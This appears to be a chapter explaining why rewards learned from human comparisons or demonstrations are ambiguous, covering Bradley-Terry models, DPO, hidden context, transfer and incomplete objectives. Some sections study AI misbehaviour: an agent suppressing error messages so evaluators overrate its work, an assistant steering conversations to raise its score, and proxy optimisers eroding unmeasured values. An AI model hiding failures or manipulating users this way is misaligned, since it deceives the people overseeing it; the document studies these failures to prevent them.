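A language model receives a *prompt* $x$, such as a question, and writes a response $y$. Developers typically have it write two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. They then train a *reward model*, usually a neural network, that gives each prompt and response a score $r(x,y)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard version from the *Bradley-Terry* model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952:

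$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\right)}.$$

This is the softmax formula with two options and $\lambda = 1$, rearranged to show that only the difference between the scores matters. A response that scores 2 more than the other should be chosen 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) justifies the formula as economists justify noisy choice, with each annotator's personal bias as the hidden influence.

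### A free number for every prompt

Suppose one user asks for a cake recipe and another asks what a hospital letter means. The language model writes a clear answer and a muddled one to each. Here are two possible reward functions:

| Reward function | Recipe, clear | Recipe, muddled | Letter, clear | Letter, muddled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours recipes | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Favours letters | −2 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

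Under both utility functions, people choose the clear recipe over the muddled one 88% of the time and the clear explanation of the letter over the muddled one 73% of the time. No number of these comparisons can tell the two functions apart, even though one ranks the clear recipe highest of the four answers and the other ranks it below both explanations of the letter.

For any function $f$, the rewards $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + f(x)$ give identical probabilities, because adding $f(x)$ changes both responses' rewards by the same amount and the probabilities depend only on the difference between them. The chooser takes the prompt $x$ as given, just as the person setting the heating took the guest as given, so $f(x)$ plays the same role as $b(z)$.

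*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two such rewards equivalent and proves that they also lead to the same trained model. This holds because developers draw the prompts from a fixed collection, and the model's only task is to respond to each one. The difference between the rewards is also harmless when a developer generates many responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one.

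It matters when somebody compares scores across prompts. If a company used the reward that favours letters and sent its lowest-scoring answers to experts for rewriting, it would send every recipe, including the clear ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and by the behaviour it produces, and not reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

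The ambiguity also matters if the model can influence the next prompt. Suppose an assistant always answers clearly, and developers train it to maximise its total score over a conversation. After explaining part of the letter, it can invite another question about the letter or steer the user towards cake. Changing the subject raises its next score from 2 to 3 under the reward that favours recipes, but lowers it from 2 to −2 under the other reward. The same comparisons could therefore produce an assistant that changes the subject or one that never does.

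Developers sometimes shift the scores to average zero for each prompt, which makes training more stable. This fixes $f$ by convention, much as an anchor action does. It treats the average response as equally good for every prompt, but the comparisons contain no evidence for that.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, takes advantage of this freedom. Ordinary fine-tuning looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty with weight $\beta$ for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is

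$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Calculating $Z(x)$ is impractical because it requires adding up a term for every possible response. But $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula then contains only the probabilities that the two language models assign to the responses, so developers can fit the policy to the comparisons without training a reward model first.

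The policy still implies a reward, the one in the equivalent set with $Z(x) = 1$. Under this reward, a model that responds as well as possible has an expected reward minus the penalty of exactly zero on every prompt. The cat's reward with $v = (0,0)$ used the same convention. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model is equally likely to write the clear and the muddled answer, the implied reward is 0.57 for the clear recipe and 0.38 for the clear explanation, whichever row of the table is true. The clear recipe's implied reward is higher only because the gap between the clear and muddled answers is larger for the recipe than for the explanation.

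### Comparisons across prompts

One way to learn about $f$ is to have people compare responses to different prompts. The clear recipe should beat the clear explanation of the letter 73% of the time under the reward that favours recipes, but only 2% of the time under the other reward. With $n$ prompts, comparing responses across $n-1$ pairs of prompts is enough to leave only one unknown constant for the whole reward, provided the pairs connect all the prompts.

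Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. They note that two responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes annotators more likely to mislabel them. In one of their examples, annotators label 67% of pairs correctly, rising to 78% if the spread of the rewards doubles. Pairing responses from different prompts widens the gaps in reward on average, and they prove that this makes the labels more accurate if the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak. In their simulations, reward models trained on pairs from different prompts did better, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar. But they scored each reward model by having it choose among 500 responses to the same prompt, where $f$ makes no difference. The annotator was also a reward model, and its ranking across prompts would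 have been arbitrary if it had learned only from comparisons within prompts.

Human annotators can interpret a comparison question in several ways. Someone asked to choose between a recipe and an explanation of a hospital letter might pick the answer that is better of its kind, the one that does more good, or the situation they would rather be in. Each interpretation leads to a different $f$.

*WildReward* (2026) tests whether scores are comparable across prompts, noting that existing benchmarks mainly check rankings of responses to the same query. It takes 948 real exchanges in which the user reacted positively or negatively, and measures how often a response that pleased its user outscores one that displeased a different user. Its reward model learns from users' reactions on one scale for all queries, and the paper credits this with making scores more consistent. This training determines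 $f$, but as a measure of how satisfied users seem. Someone who has just had a worrying letter explained may sound less pleased than someone who got a new recipe, even if the explanation helped them more.

*Poolwise* (2026) examines reward models used to select responses from a pool that covers many prompts. It rescores each response under a different prompt, such as an unrelated one or a fixed generic instruction. It also pairs every prompt with the same generic reply to measure how much of a score comes from the prompt alone. These tests can detect a large $f$, but showing whether $f$ matches what people want requires evidence from outside the reward model.

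### Comparing whole histories

A person can also compare two *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions, such as recordings of two journeys to work. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited such comparisons would reveal if the person's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, with the discounted return as the score.

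| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a noisy agent | Potential shaping, and how an average reward divides among the possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping that adds the same amount to every trajectory, and rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories of any length | Rewards for impossible moves |

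Comparisons reveal more about the reward than demonstrations do because people compare what actually happened. The commuter would behave the same way with a reward of −1 for every wet ride as with a reward of −4 for the one in four that ends in rust. If the commuter compares a wet ride that ended in rust with one that didn't, they should be indifferent under the first reward and prefer the rust-free ride 98% of the time under the second.

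Comparisons can also reveal how much people care about things they can't control. In the heating example, the two utility functions led to the same behaviour every evening, but they should lead to different choices between an evening with the guest and high heating and an evening alone with low heating. The person who likes company should choose the evening with the guest 99.8% of the time, and the person who prefers solitude should choose it 2% of the time. This works only if they judge the whole evening. If they think the question is about the heating, they will ignore the guest, and the learner again won't be able to tell the two utility functions apart.

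Comparisons of complete trajectories can reveal potential shaping if it adds different amounts for different starting points. Shaping the cat's reward with $v = (10,0)$ adds 10 to every trajectory that starts in room A and nothing to those that start in room B, so comparing trajectories from different rooms would reveal it. For a language model, the prompt is the starting point. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing any comparison.

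Allowing trajectories of any length removes all ambiguity from shaping, because a single move can then be compared with an empty trajectory, whose return is zero. People seem unlikely to make that comparison.

Skalse and colleagues stress that these results depend on the exact form of the noise. Mistakes are informative here, as they are in demonstrations, because a person who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the returns. That order is not always enough to find the best policy when outcomes are uncertain.

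### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

So far, we have assumed that the person comparing two outcomes knows what they were. But a user who asks an AI agent to install software usually sees only a summary of its work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who forms a belief about what happened from what they can see, then chooses according to the return they expect. A learner that ignores the evaluator's limited view will train the agent to look good to the evaluator.

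In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent has to install two packages and can add a command that hides error messages. If the second package doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure unlikely will prefer this log to one with an error message, so the agent learns to hide its errors. They call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent looks better by making the evaluator overestimate its performance more. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the agent accepts a worse result so that the evaluator underestimates its performance less. For example, it might produce a long log that nobody wants, to prove to a sceptical user that an installation worked.

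Their main theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. Under that assumption, a trained policy that is not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with any truly optimal policy that looks worse to the evaluator. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation.

Knowing exactly what the evaluator believes doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a log shows a successful installation, and the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent had switched error messages off. If success is worth 10 with the messages on and 5 with them off, the evaluator values this log at 9. Values of 0 and 45, respectively, give the same average, so they fit the evaluator's choices equally well, but an agent trained on them would always switch the messages off. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which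 policy is best in the original environment.

The ambiguity disappears in some cases, including the example with the long log. In those cases, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. In four tests with a simulated evaluator, the standard method always learned the wrong policy, while a method that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs learned the right one in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons had left the return ambiguous.

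But nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a program works and whether its code is tidy. The true return is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The evaluator's feedback uses the same values but weights each one by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present.

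Suppose an evaluator assumes that all tidy code works, and sees only tidy code. Every program then seems to have both features, so the feedback reveals only the sum of their values. If the sum is 6, working might be worth 5 and tidiness 1, or the reverse, so a tidy program that fails could be worth either 1 or 5. Feedback on an untidy program that the evaluator knows works would separate the two values. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the return if the features of everything that can really happen are weighted sums of the features the evaluator believes they have seen. The evaluator can be wrong about every case, as long as the learner knows what the evaluator believes in each one.

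In practice the learner won't have an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré show that it can use a different model, provided it can express every combination of return and feedback that the true one allows and still leaves no ambiguity about the return. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of large AI models, but have not tested this.

### Influences the learner cannot see

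Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the learner's data, such as who made them. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States.

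Suppose all users value essay tips at 1. Low-income students, who make up 20% of users, value grant information at 10, and everyone else values it at 0. On average, grant information is worth 2 and essay tips 1. But if everybody picks what they prefer, essay tips win 80% of the comparisons, and the reward model ranks them higher. The comparisons would be exactly the same if low-income students valued grant information at only 3, but then grant information would be worth 0.6 on average, less than essay tips.

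Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, however much of it there is. A Bradley-Terry model instead recovers the ranking by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The two rankings agree if the hidden context affects every option in the same random way, independently of the others. They disagree when a minority cares much more than the majority, as the low-income students do. Recording each student's income would show that the two groups want different things, but if the students chose without error, their choices would still not show how strongly they want them.

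"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" (2023) tried to detect hidden context by estimating a range of scores for each response. Half of the training comparisons favored the more helpful response and half the more harmless one, but the data didn't label which was which. On prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, a standard reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. Judging each response by the low end of its range cut this to 13%.

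*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) later applied similar reasoning to evaluators' attention. It describes evaluators who fall back on defaults, such as a preference for concise answers, when they don't read carefully. Suppose one answer is better by 5 points, but a hurried evaluator notices only a fifth of that difference and gives the worse answer 2 extra points for being shorter. The evaluator then favours the worse answer by 1 point, and the fitted reward also scores it 1 point higher. Without further restrictions, different combinations of reward, attention and defaults can explain the same choices.

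The paper gives a test of whether any score can explain a set of comparisons. If A beats B with log-odds of 1, and B beats C with log-odds of 1, then A must beat C with log-odds of 2. Careless choices can fail this test, but choices that steadily favor concise answers pass it, because a score can represent brevity as easily as quality.

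## When can a reward learned from demonstrations be relied on?

Many rewards usually fit a set of demonstrations equally well, and a learning algorithm returns one of them. Whether the choice of reward matters depends on the goal, which may be to copy the demonstrator, predict what they would do in a new setting or act on their behalf.

### Copying the demonstrator

If a robot works in the same environment as the demonstrator, it can use any reward consistent with the demonstrations, because all of them lead to the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, which inferred travellers' preferences between routes from 110 million Google Maps trips. The reward had 360 million parameters, and using it to recommend routes improved overall route quality by 16–24%.

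Recommendations like these can be good even if the reward is badly wrong. Suppose a route's reward is the sum of the points along it, and somebody adds a point for every metre the road climbs and subtracts one for every metre it descends. All routes from a given house to a given office have the same net climb, so their totals change by the same amount and the best route stays the same. This is potential shaping, with height as the potential. The change would matter if the app also used the reward to suggest where to have lunch, because it would favour cafés on higher ground.

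Copying can also fail if the robot is too wide for the demonstrator's route. The robot then has to choose another route, and the rewards that fit an optimal agent can rank the other routes differently, as they did with the cat's two poor plans.

### Moving to a new environment

Predicting behaviour in a new environment is harder. Skalse and Abate consider a reward learned with one set of transition probabilities and used with another. They prove that, however small the difference, the rewards that fit the original behaviour include two that rank policies in opposite, or almost opposite, orders in the new environment. This holds under all three standard behavioural models. The same happens if the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next.

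One of their examples is a grid of squares on which an agent can try to move up, down, left or right. The grid wraps around, so the edges don't matter. The ground is slippery, and an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work in the same way. Here are two rewards that fit the same behaviour:

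| Where the agent actually moves | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally to the right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally to the left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, since −1, 2 and 2 also average 1. Trying to go left earns −1 under both, and trying to go up or down earns 0. If the ground then dries and every move goes where the agent intends, an agent with the first reward goes right and one with the second goes left.

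If the agent slipped only once in 50 moves, the diagonal rewards in the second column would have to be 99 and −99 for the example to work. An analyst who could rule out such large rewards would be safer. The analyst could also assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on where the agent lands. That excludes this example but not every failure, since the three cats' rewards had that form and the cats still behaved differently once somebody shut the door.

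A reward can also fail in a new setting because it assigns value to a means as if it were an end. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent receives a large reward for reaching a goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. A proxy reward is correct except at a useful intermediate step, where it gives a twentieth of the goal's reward. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays at the intermediate step forever, because it can collect the smaller reward there all the time.

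### Predictions that don't depend on the choice of reward

Some predictions are reliable even though the reward is ambiguous, because every reward that fits the data leads to the same prediction. Economists call a prediction about a changed environment a *counterfactual*. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) work out which counterfactuals are identified in this sense.

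One of their examples is a firm that decides each year whether to be in a market. In the year it enters, it pays an entry cost and earns nothing. In later years it earns revenue minus a fixed cost, and when it leaves it sells its equipment for a scrap value. Economists rarely have data on these amounts, so they often set one of them to zero. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the first column below shows the true values.

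| | Truth | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 100 | 28 | 145 |
| Fixed cost per year | 5 | 13 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 80 | 0 | 130 |
| Gain from entering and leaving a year later | −28 | −28 | −28 |
| The same, with a subsidy of 20 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| The same, with a subsidy of 20% of the entry cost | −8 | −22.4 | 1 |

The predicted behaviour is the same in all three columns, both without a subsidy and with a subsidy of 20. The columns differ only by potential shaping, and adding the same fixed amount to each doesn't change that difference. The predictions differ under a subsidy of 20%, because 20% of the entry cost is a different amount in each column. An economist who had set the fixed cost to zero would predict that firms enter and leave repeatedly to collect the subsidy. Kalouptsidi and colleagues describe the same error in their own simulations,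 and add that setting the scrap value to zero can even lead to predictions in the wrong direction.

In their general results, predictions are safe if a policy adds amounts that the analyst can specify in advance, or removes an action without changing anything else, as in the earlier example of the bus strike. Predictions are generally unsafe if a policy changes some rewards by a percentage, gives one group the costs of another, or changes the transition probabilities. The analyst can check most cases from the transition probabilities alone, without estimating the reward. If the analyst has a correct formula for the reward, more predictions are safe, including many about how firms would respond if demand became more volatile.

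Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested this on American farmland, using Paul Scott's model of how field owners decide whether to plant crops. Scott had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues rejected this assumption after using land resale prices to measure the value function, which cannot be recovered from choices alone. The original and corrected models still predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But their predictions differed for a rise in replanting costs, which a fertiliser tax might cause, and could even go in opposite directions.

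A reward function can predict behaviour correctly and still mismeasure welfare. If a reform doubled every payoff, all the reward functions that fit the old behaviour would predict the same new behaviour but give different values for the agent's gain in welfare. If the reform instead added fixed amounts to the payoffs, the data would identify both the new behaviour and the change in welfare. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues say that only a narrow set of counterfactuals has a single answer, and study how far the data can limit the possible answers for the others.

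In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a reward that reproduces today's routes may not credibly predict the effects of even simple changes, such as a toll, which adds a fixed charge, or a road closure, which removes an action. A flexible reward can absorb the effects of data errors or unavailable roads, and drivers who avoid a closed road slow traffic on the roads they switch to. To predict the effect of a toll, the analyst also has to know how much money a unit of reward is worth. Tran, Bui and Mai find that transport researchers have little evidence so far on real interventions or on transfer from one road network to another.

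Watching the agent in several environments also makes more predictions reliable. Rolland and colleagues show that two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third exactly when watching the agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward. They turn this into a test on the rank of a matrix. With $n$ states, the third environment adds $n$ unknowns, the values of its states. The prediction is reliable if adding its equations raises the rank by exactly $n$, because the new equations then determine only those unknowns and don't constrain the reward further.

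In a special case, the observer sees the agent act in one environment with two different discount factors, or levels of patience. The observer can then predict its behaviour with any other discount factor, provided some action can be taken before or after any other single action without changing the probabilities of where the agent ends up. Waiting always meets this condition if it leaves everything unchanged.

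### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

The results so far assume that the observer knows what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) instead considers an observer who can measure an AI system's utility after each decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, but doesn't know what the system believes about cause and effect.

The system is assumed to have an internal causal model and to choose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. It is also assumed to be *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where it was trained. The observer has seen those effects too.

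In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. During training, 40% of patients have their blood pressure under control. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half of them. The hospital now gives everybody a second drug that controls blood pressure. The training data don't show how well either treatment would work for the other 60% once their blood pressure is under control. The AI could believe that treatment A will work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients and treatment B for anywhere from 20% to 80%, so it could choose either one.

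If 80% of the patients had had controlled blood pressure during training, the ranges would be 80–100% for A and 40–60% for B, and the AI would certainly choose A. The main theorem generalises this comparison. Suppose somebody fixes a variable at the value $z$, and the AI has no other information about the case. The observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

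$$P_d(z)\,E_d[Y|z] > P_{d^*}(z)\,E_{d^*}[Y|z] + 1 - P_{d^*}(z).$$

Here $P_d(z)$ is how often the variable had that value in training under decision $d$, and $E_d[Y|z]$ is the average utility in those cases. The left side is the worst the AI could expect from $d$, and the right side is the best it could expect from $d^*$.

Bellot and colleagues also show that if the AI knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. Training the AI in several environments narrows the ranges. If the AI pursues a goal that is only correlated with the utility the observer measures, the ranges widen, and if there is no known link between the two, the ranges are uninformative. So knowing an agent's goal, like knowing its beliefs, doesn't make it predictable in new conditions.

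### Control over things the demonstrator took as given

A further difficulty is that a machine acting for somebody may be able to change things that the person could not. In the heating example, two utility functions fit every evening's choice, but one describes someone who likes company and the other someone who avoids it. An assistant that only sets the heating can use either. If it can also send invitations, it might fill the house every evening or keep everybody away, depending on which one it uses. Making the assistant more altruistic wouldn't solve this, just as extra altruism didn't help the AI partners that had learned the wrong rewards in the simulated kitchen.

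If an analyst leaves guests out of the reward to try to be neutral, the assistant will be indifferent to them and would turn them all away to save a little on heating.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when an objective leaves out something people care about. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and a human's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot is given a *proxy utility function* that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. The robot then changes the world step by step until its proxy utility is as high as possible.

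Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher on the proxy by reducing that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes.

They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can go below zero, and the site starts with 1 for revenue and engagement and 7 for diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. The designers tell the robot to raise revenue and engagement. If it raises these two equally and lowers the other two equally, utility first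 climbs to 20, when all four attributes are 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. A designer who checked halfway through would think the objective was working.

The second theorem concerns how low the human's utility can fall. It assumes that utility cannot stay above any fixed level while some attribute rises or falls without limit. Under this assumption, the robot will eventually push utility down to any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the assumption fails, there is some proxy the robot can optimise as far as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. For example, suppose someone has two bank accounts with unlimited free overdrafts and cares only about the total. A robot that maximises the balance of one account will run up a debt in the other, but this does the owner no harm.

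### How far the theorem applies

Despite the second theorem, an incomplete objective doesn't always lead to disaster, because many attributes can fall only so far. For example, if the website had started with 10 for revenue and zero for everything else, the same robot would have raised utility from 10 to 14.1. The theorem also requires that the robot optimise its objective without limit and that the objective never change. A robot that stopped early, or whose designers checked on it, might do only good.

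Learned rewards depend most on the assumption that the robot can trade every attribute against the others. A reward that leaves out the weather is harmless as long as nobody can change the weather. Leaving something out becomes dangerous when a machine gains control over it and the demonstrator had none, because the demonstrations provide no evidence of how much it matters.

The model also covers only attributes that the reward omits. A learning algorithm that picks any reward that fits the demonstrations may instead give one of these variables an arbitrary value, perhaps with the wrong sign. If the sign is wrong, the machine would actively make things worse, even when doing so freed no resources.

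### Evidence in the state of the world

One response is to look for evidence outside the demonstrations. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues point out that when a robot arrives in a home, the people who live there have already arranged much of it as they want it. Suppose the robot is told to cross a room with a vase in the way. The vase is intact, although people have walked through the room many times. The robot can infer that they took care to avoid the vase, and go around it too.

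The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the vase would be to survive if people didn't care about it. If someone who didn't care would break it on one crossing in 20, it would survive 60 crossings about 5% of the time. Finding it intact would multiply the odds that people care about it by about 22. The robot therefore needs to know how people could have moved around the room and how long they have been using it. Shah and colleagues built an algorithm that does this calculation with the entropy-regularised model, and tested it in small simulated environments. It inferred some side effects to avoid and some of people's preferences about how things should be arranged.

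The state of a home can fill gaps left by a short demonstration, because it reflects years of choices. But this works only for things that people could have changed. A vase on a high shelf would be intact whether or not anyone liked it, and the local climate is not evidence of whether the family enjoys rain.

### Staying uncertain and asking

A machine can keep track of all the plausible rewards instead of picking one. Suppose the assistant thinks the two utility functions in the heating example are equally likely. The best evening alone is worth 3 under both, while the best evening with a guest is worth 9 under one and −1 under the other. Inviting somebody therefore gains 6 or loses 4, an average gain of 1. If the assistant asks first, it gains 6 half the time and loses nothing the other half, an average gain of 3. Asking is worth 2 more than inviting somebody straight away, so the assistant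 should ask unless the question itself lowers utility by more than 2.

Hadfield-Menell (2021) shows in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that uncertainty about what people want gives a machine a reason to seek their supervision. He applies the idea to rewards that designers write by hand. The machine treats such a reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind when writing it, rather than following it literally. If a new situation contains something the designer never considered, the machine remains uncertain about it and can avoid it.

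The machine's uncertainty has to cover what the person cares about. If guests are irrelevant under every reward it considers, it expects to gain nothing by asking about them. Hadfield-Menell analyses a robot that learns from a person's orders but uses a model of their preferences that omits something they care about. However long the robot learns, it always has some chance of taking a worse action than it could have.

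Asking also requires the person and the machine to understand each other. People can teach faster by choosing informative actions, and Hadfield-Menell shows that this can be much more efficient than having the machine imitate them. But he also found that when a person uses their choices purely as signals, the results can be arbitrarily bad if the machine interprets the signals differently from how the person intended.

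### Acting cautiously

When asking is impractical, the machine can limit itself to actions that every plausible reward favours. Both heating functions favour high heating when a guest is there, so the assistant can safely turn the heating up. The two functions differ on invitations, so it sends none.

Taken literally, this rule would often prevent the machine from doing anything. A person's heating choices are consistent with any degree of liking or disliking guests. So if an action slightly changes the chance of a visit, as clearing snow from the path does, it is a terrible mistake under some reward that fits those choices. The machine needs either a prior that makes extreme rewards unlikely or a tolerance for small changes, and it can't get either from the observed choices.

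Other proposals penalise a machine's impact on the world directly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite one by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, which compares the world with how it would have been if the machine had never existed. A version for the recommendation website would keep diversity and well-being at 7. Because the site has no spare resources, the robot could then only shift the balance between revenue and engagement, and utility would stay at 16 instead of reaching 20. This kind of caution also leaves existing problems in place, such as a leaking roof that the owner probably wants fixed.

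Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people change the objective at regular intervals, depending on the state of the world. They show that this can make people better off even if the robot pursues each objective in the least helpful way. In the example, the designers could switch to promoting diversity and well-being once these had fallen to 5. But they would need to know that well-being had fallen, and they left it out of the objective because it is extremely hard to measure.

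### Are preferences the right target?

All these responses try to find out, or to respect, what a person prefers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal. They say that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may be too different to measure on a single scale. They also object that expected utility theory gives no basis for judging which preferences are acceptable, so a machine could faithfully serve cruel ones. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected have a say in these standards.

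This proposal is useful in practice when a reward is ambiguous. A human housekeeper doesn't need to know how much an employer likes company to know that housekeepers don't invite strangers to dinner without asking. A similar rule for machines would protect the employer whichever utility function is correct. It would also protect the neighbours, whose interests may not appear in the employer's utility function.

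Defenders of preference learning can reply that roles leave many details unspecified. A good housekeeper still has to find out how warm the employer likes the house, and inferring preferences is a natural way to do that. Preferences would also partly shape any standards that people negotiate for a role. A machine that instead learns the standards by watching good housekeepers faces the same problem again, because a housekeeper who never invites strangers may be following a rule or may just know that this employer likes a quiet evening.

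The objection about incommensurable values is harder to answer, but it doesn't rule out utility functions. Economists can use a set of utility functions to represent a person who finds two options incomparable, and treat one option as better only when every function in the set ranks it higher. A cautious machine would handle this set in much the same way as a set of rewards it couldn't tell apart. But while asking the person can resolve uncertainty about which reward is correct, it may not settle a question the person has no answer to.
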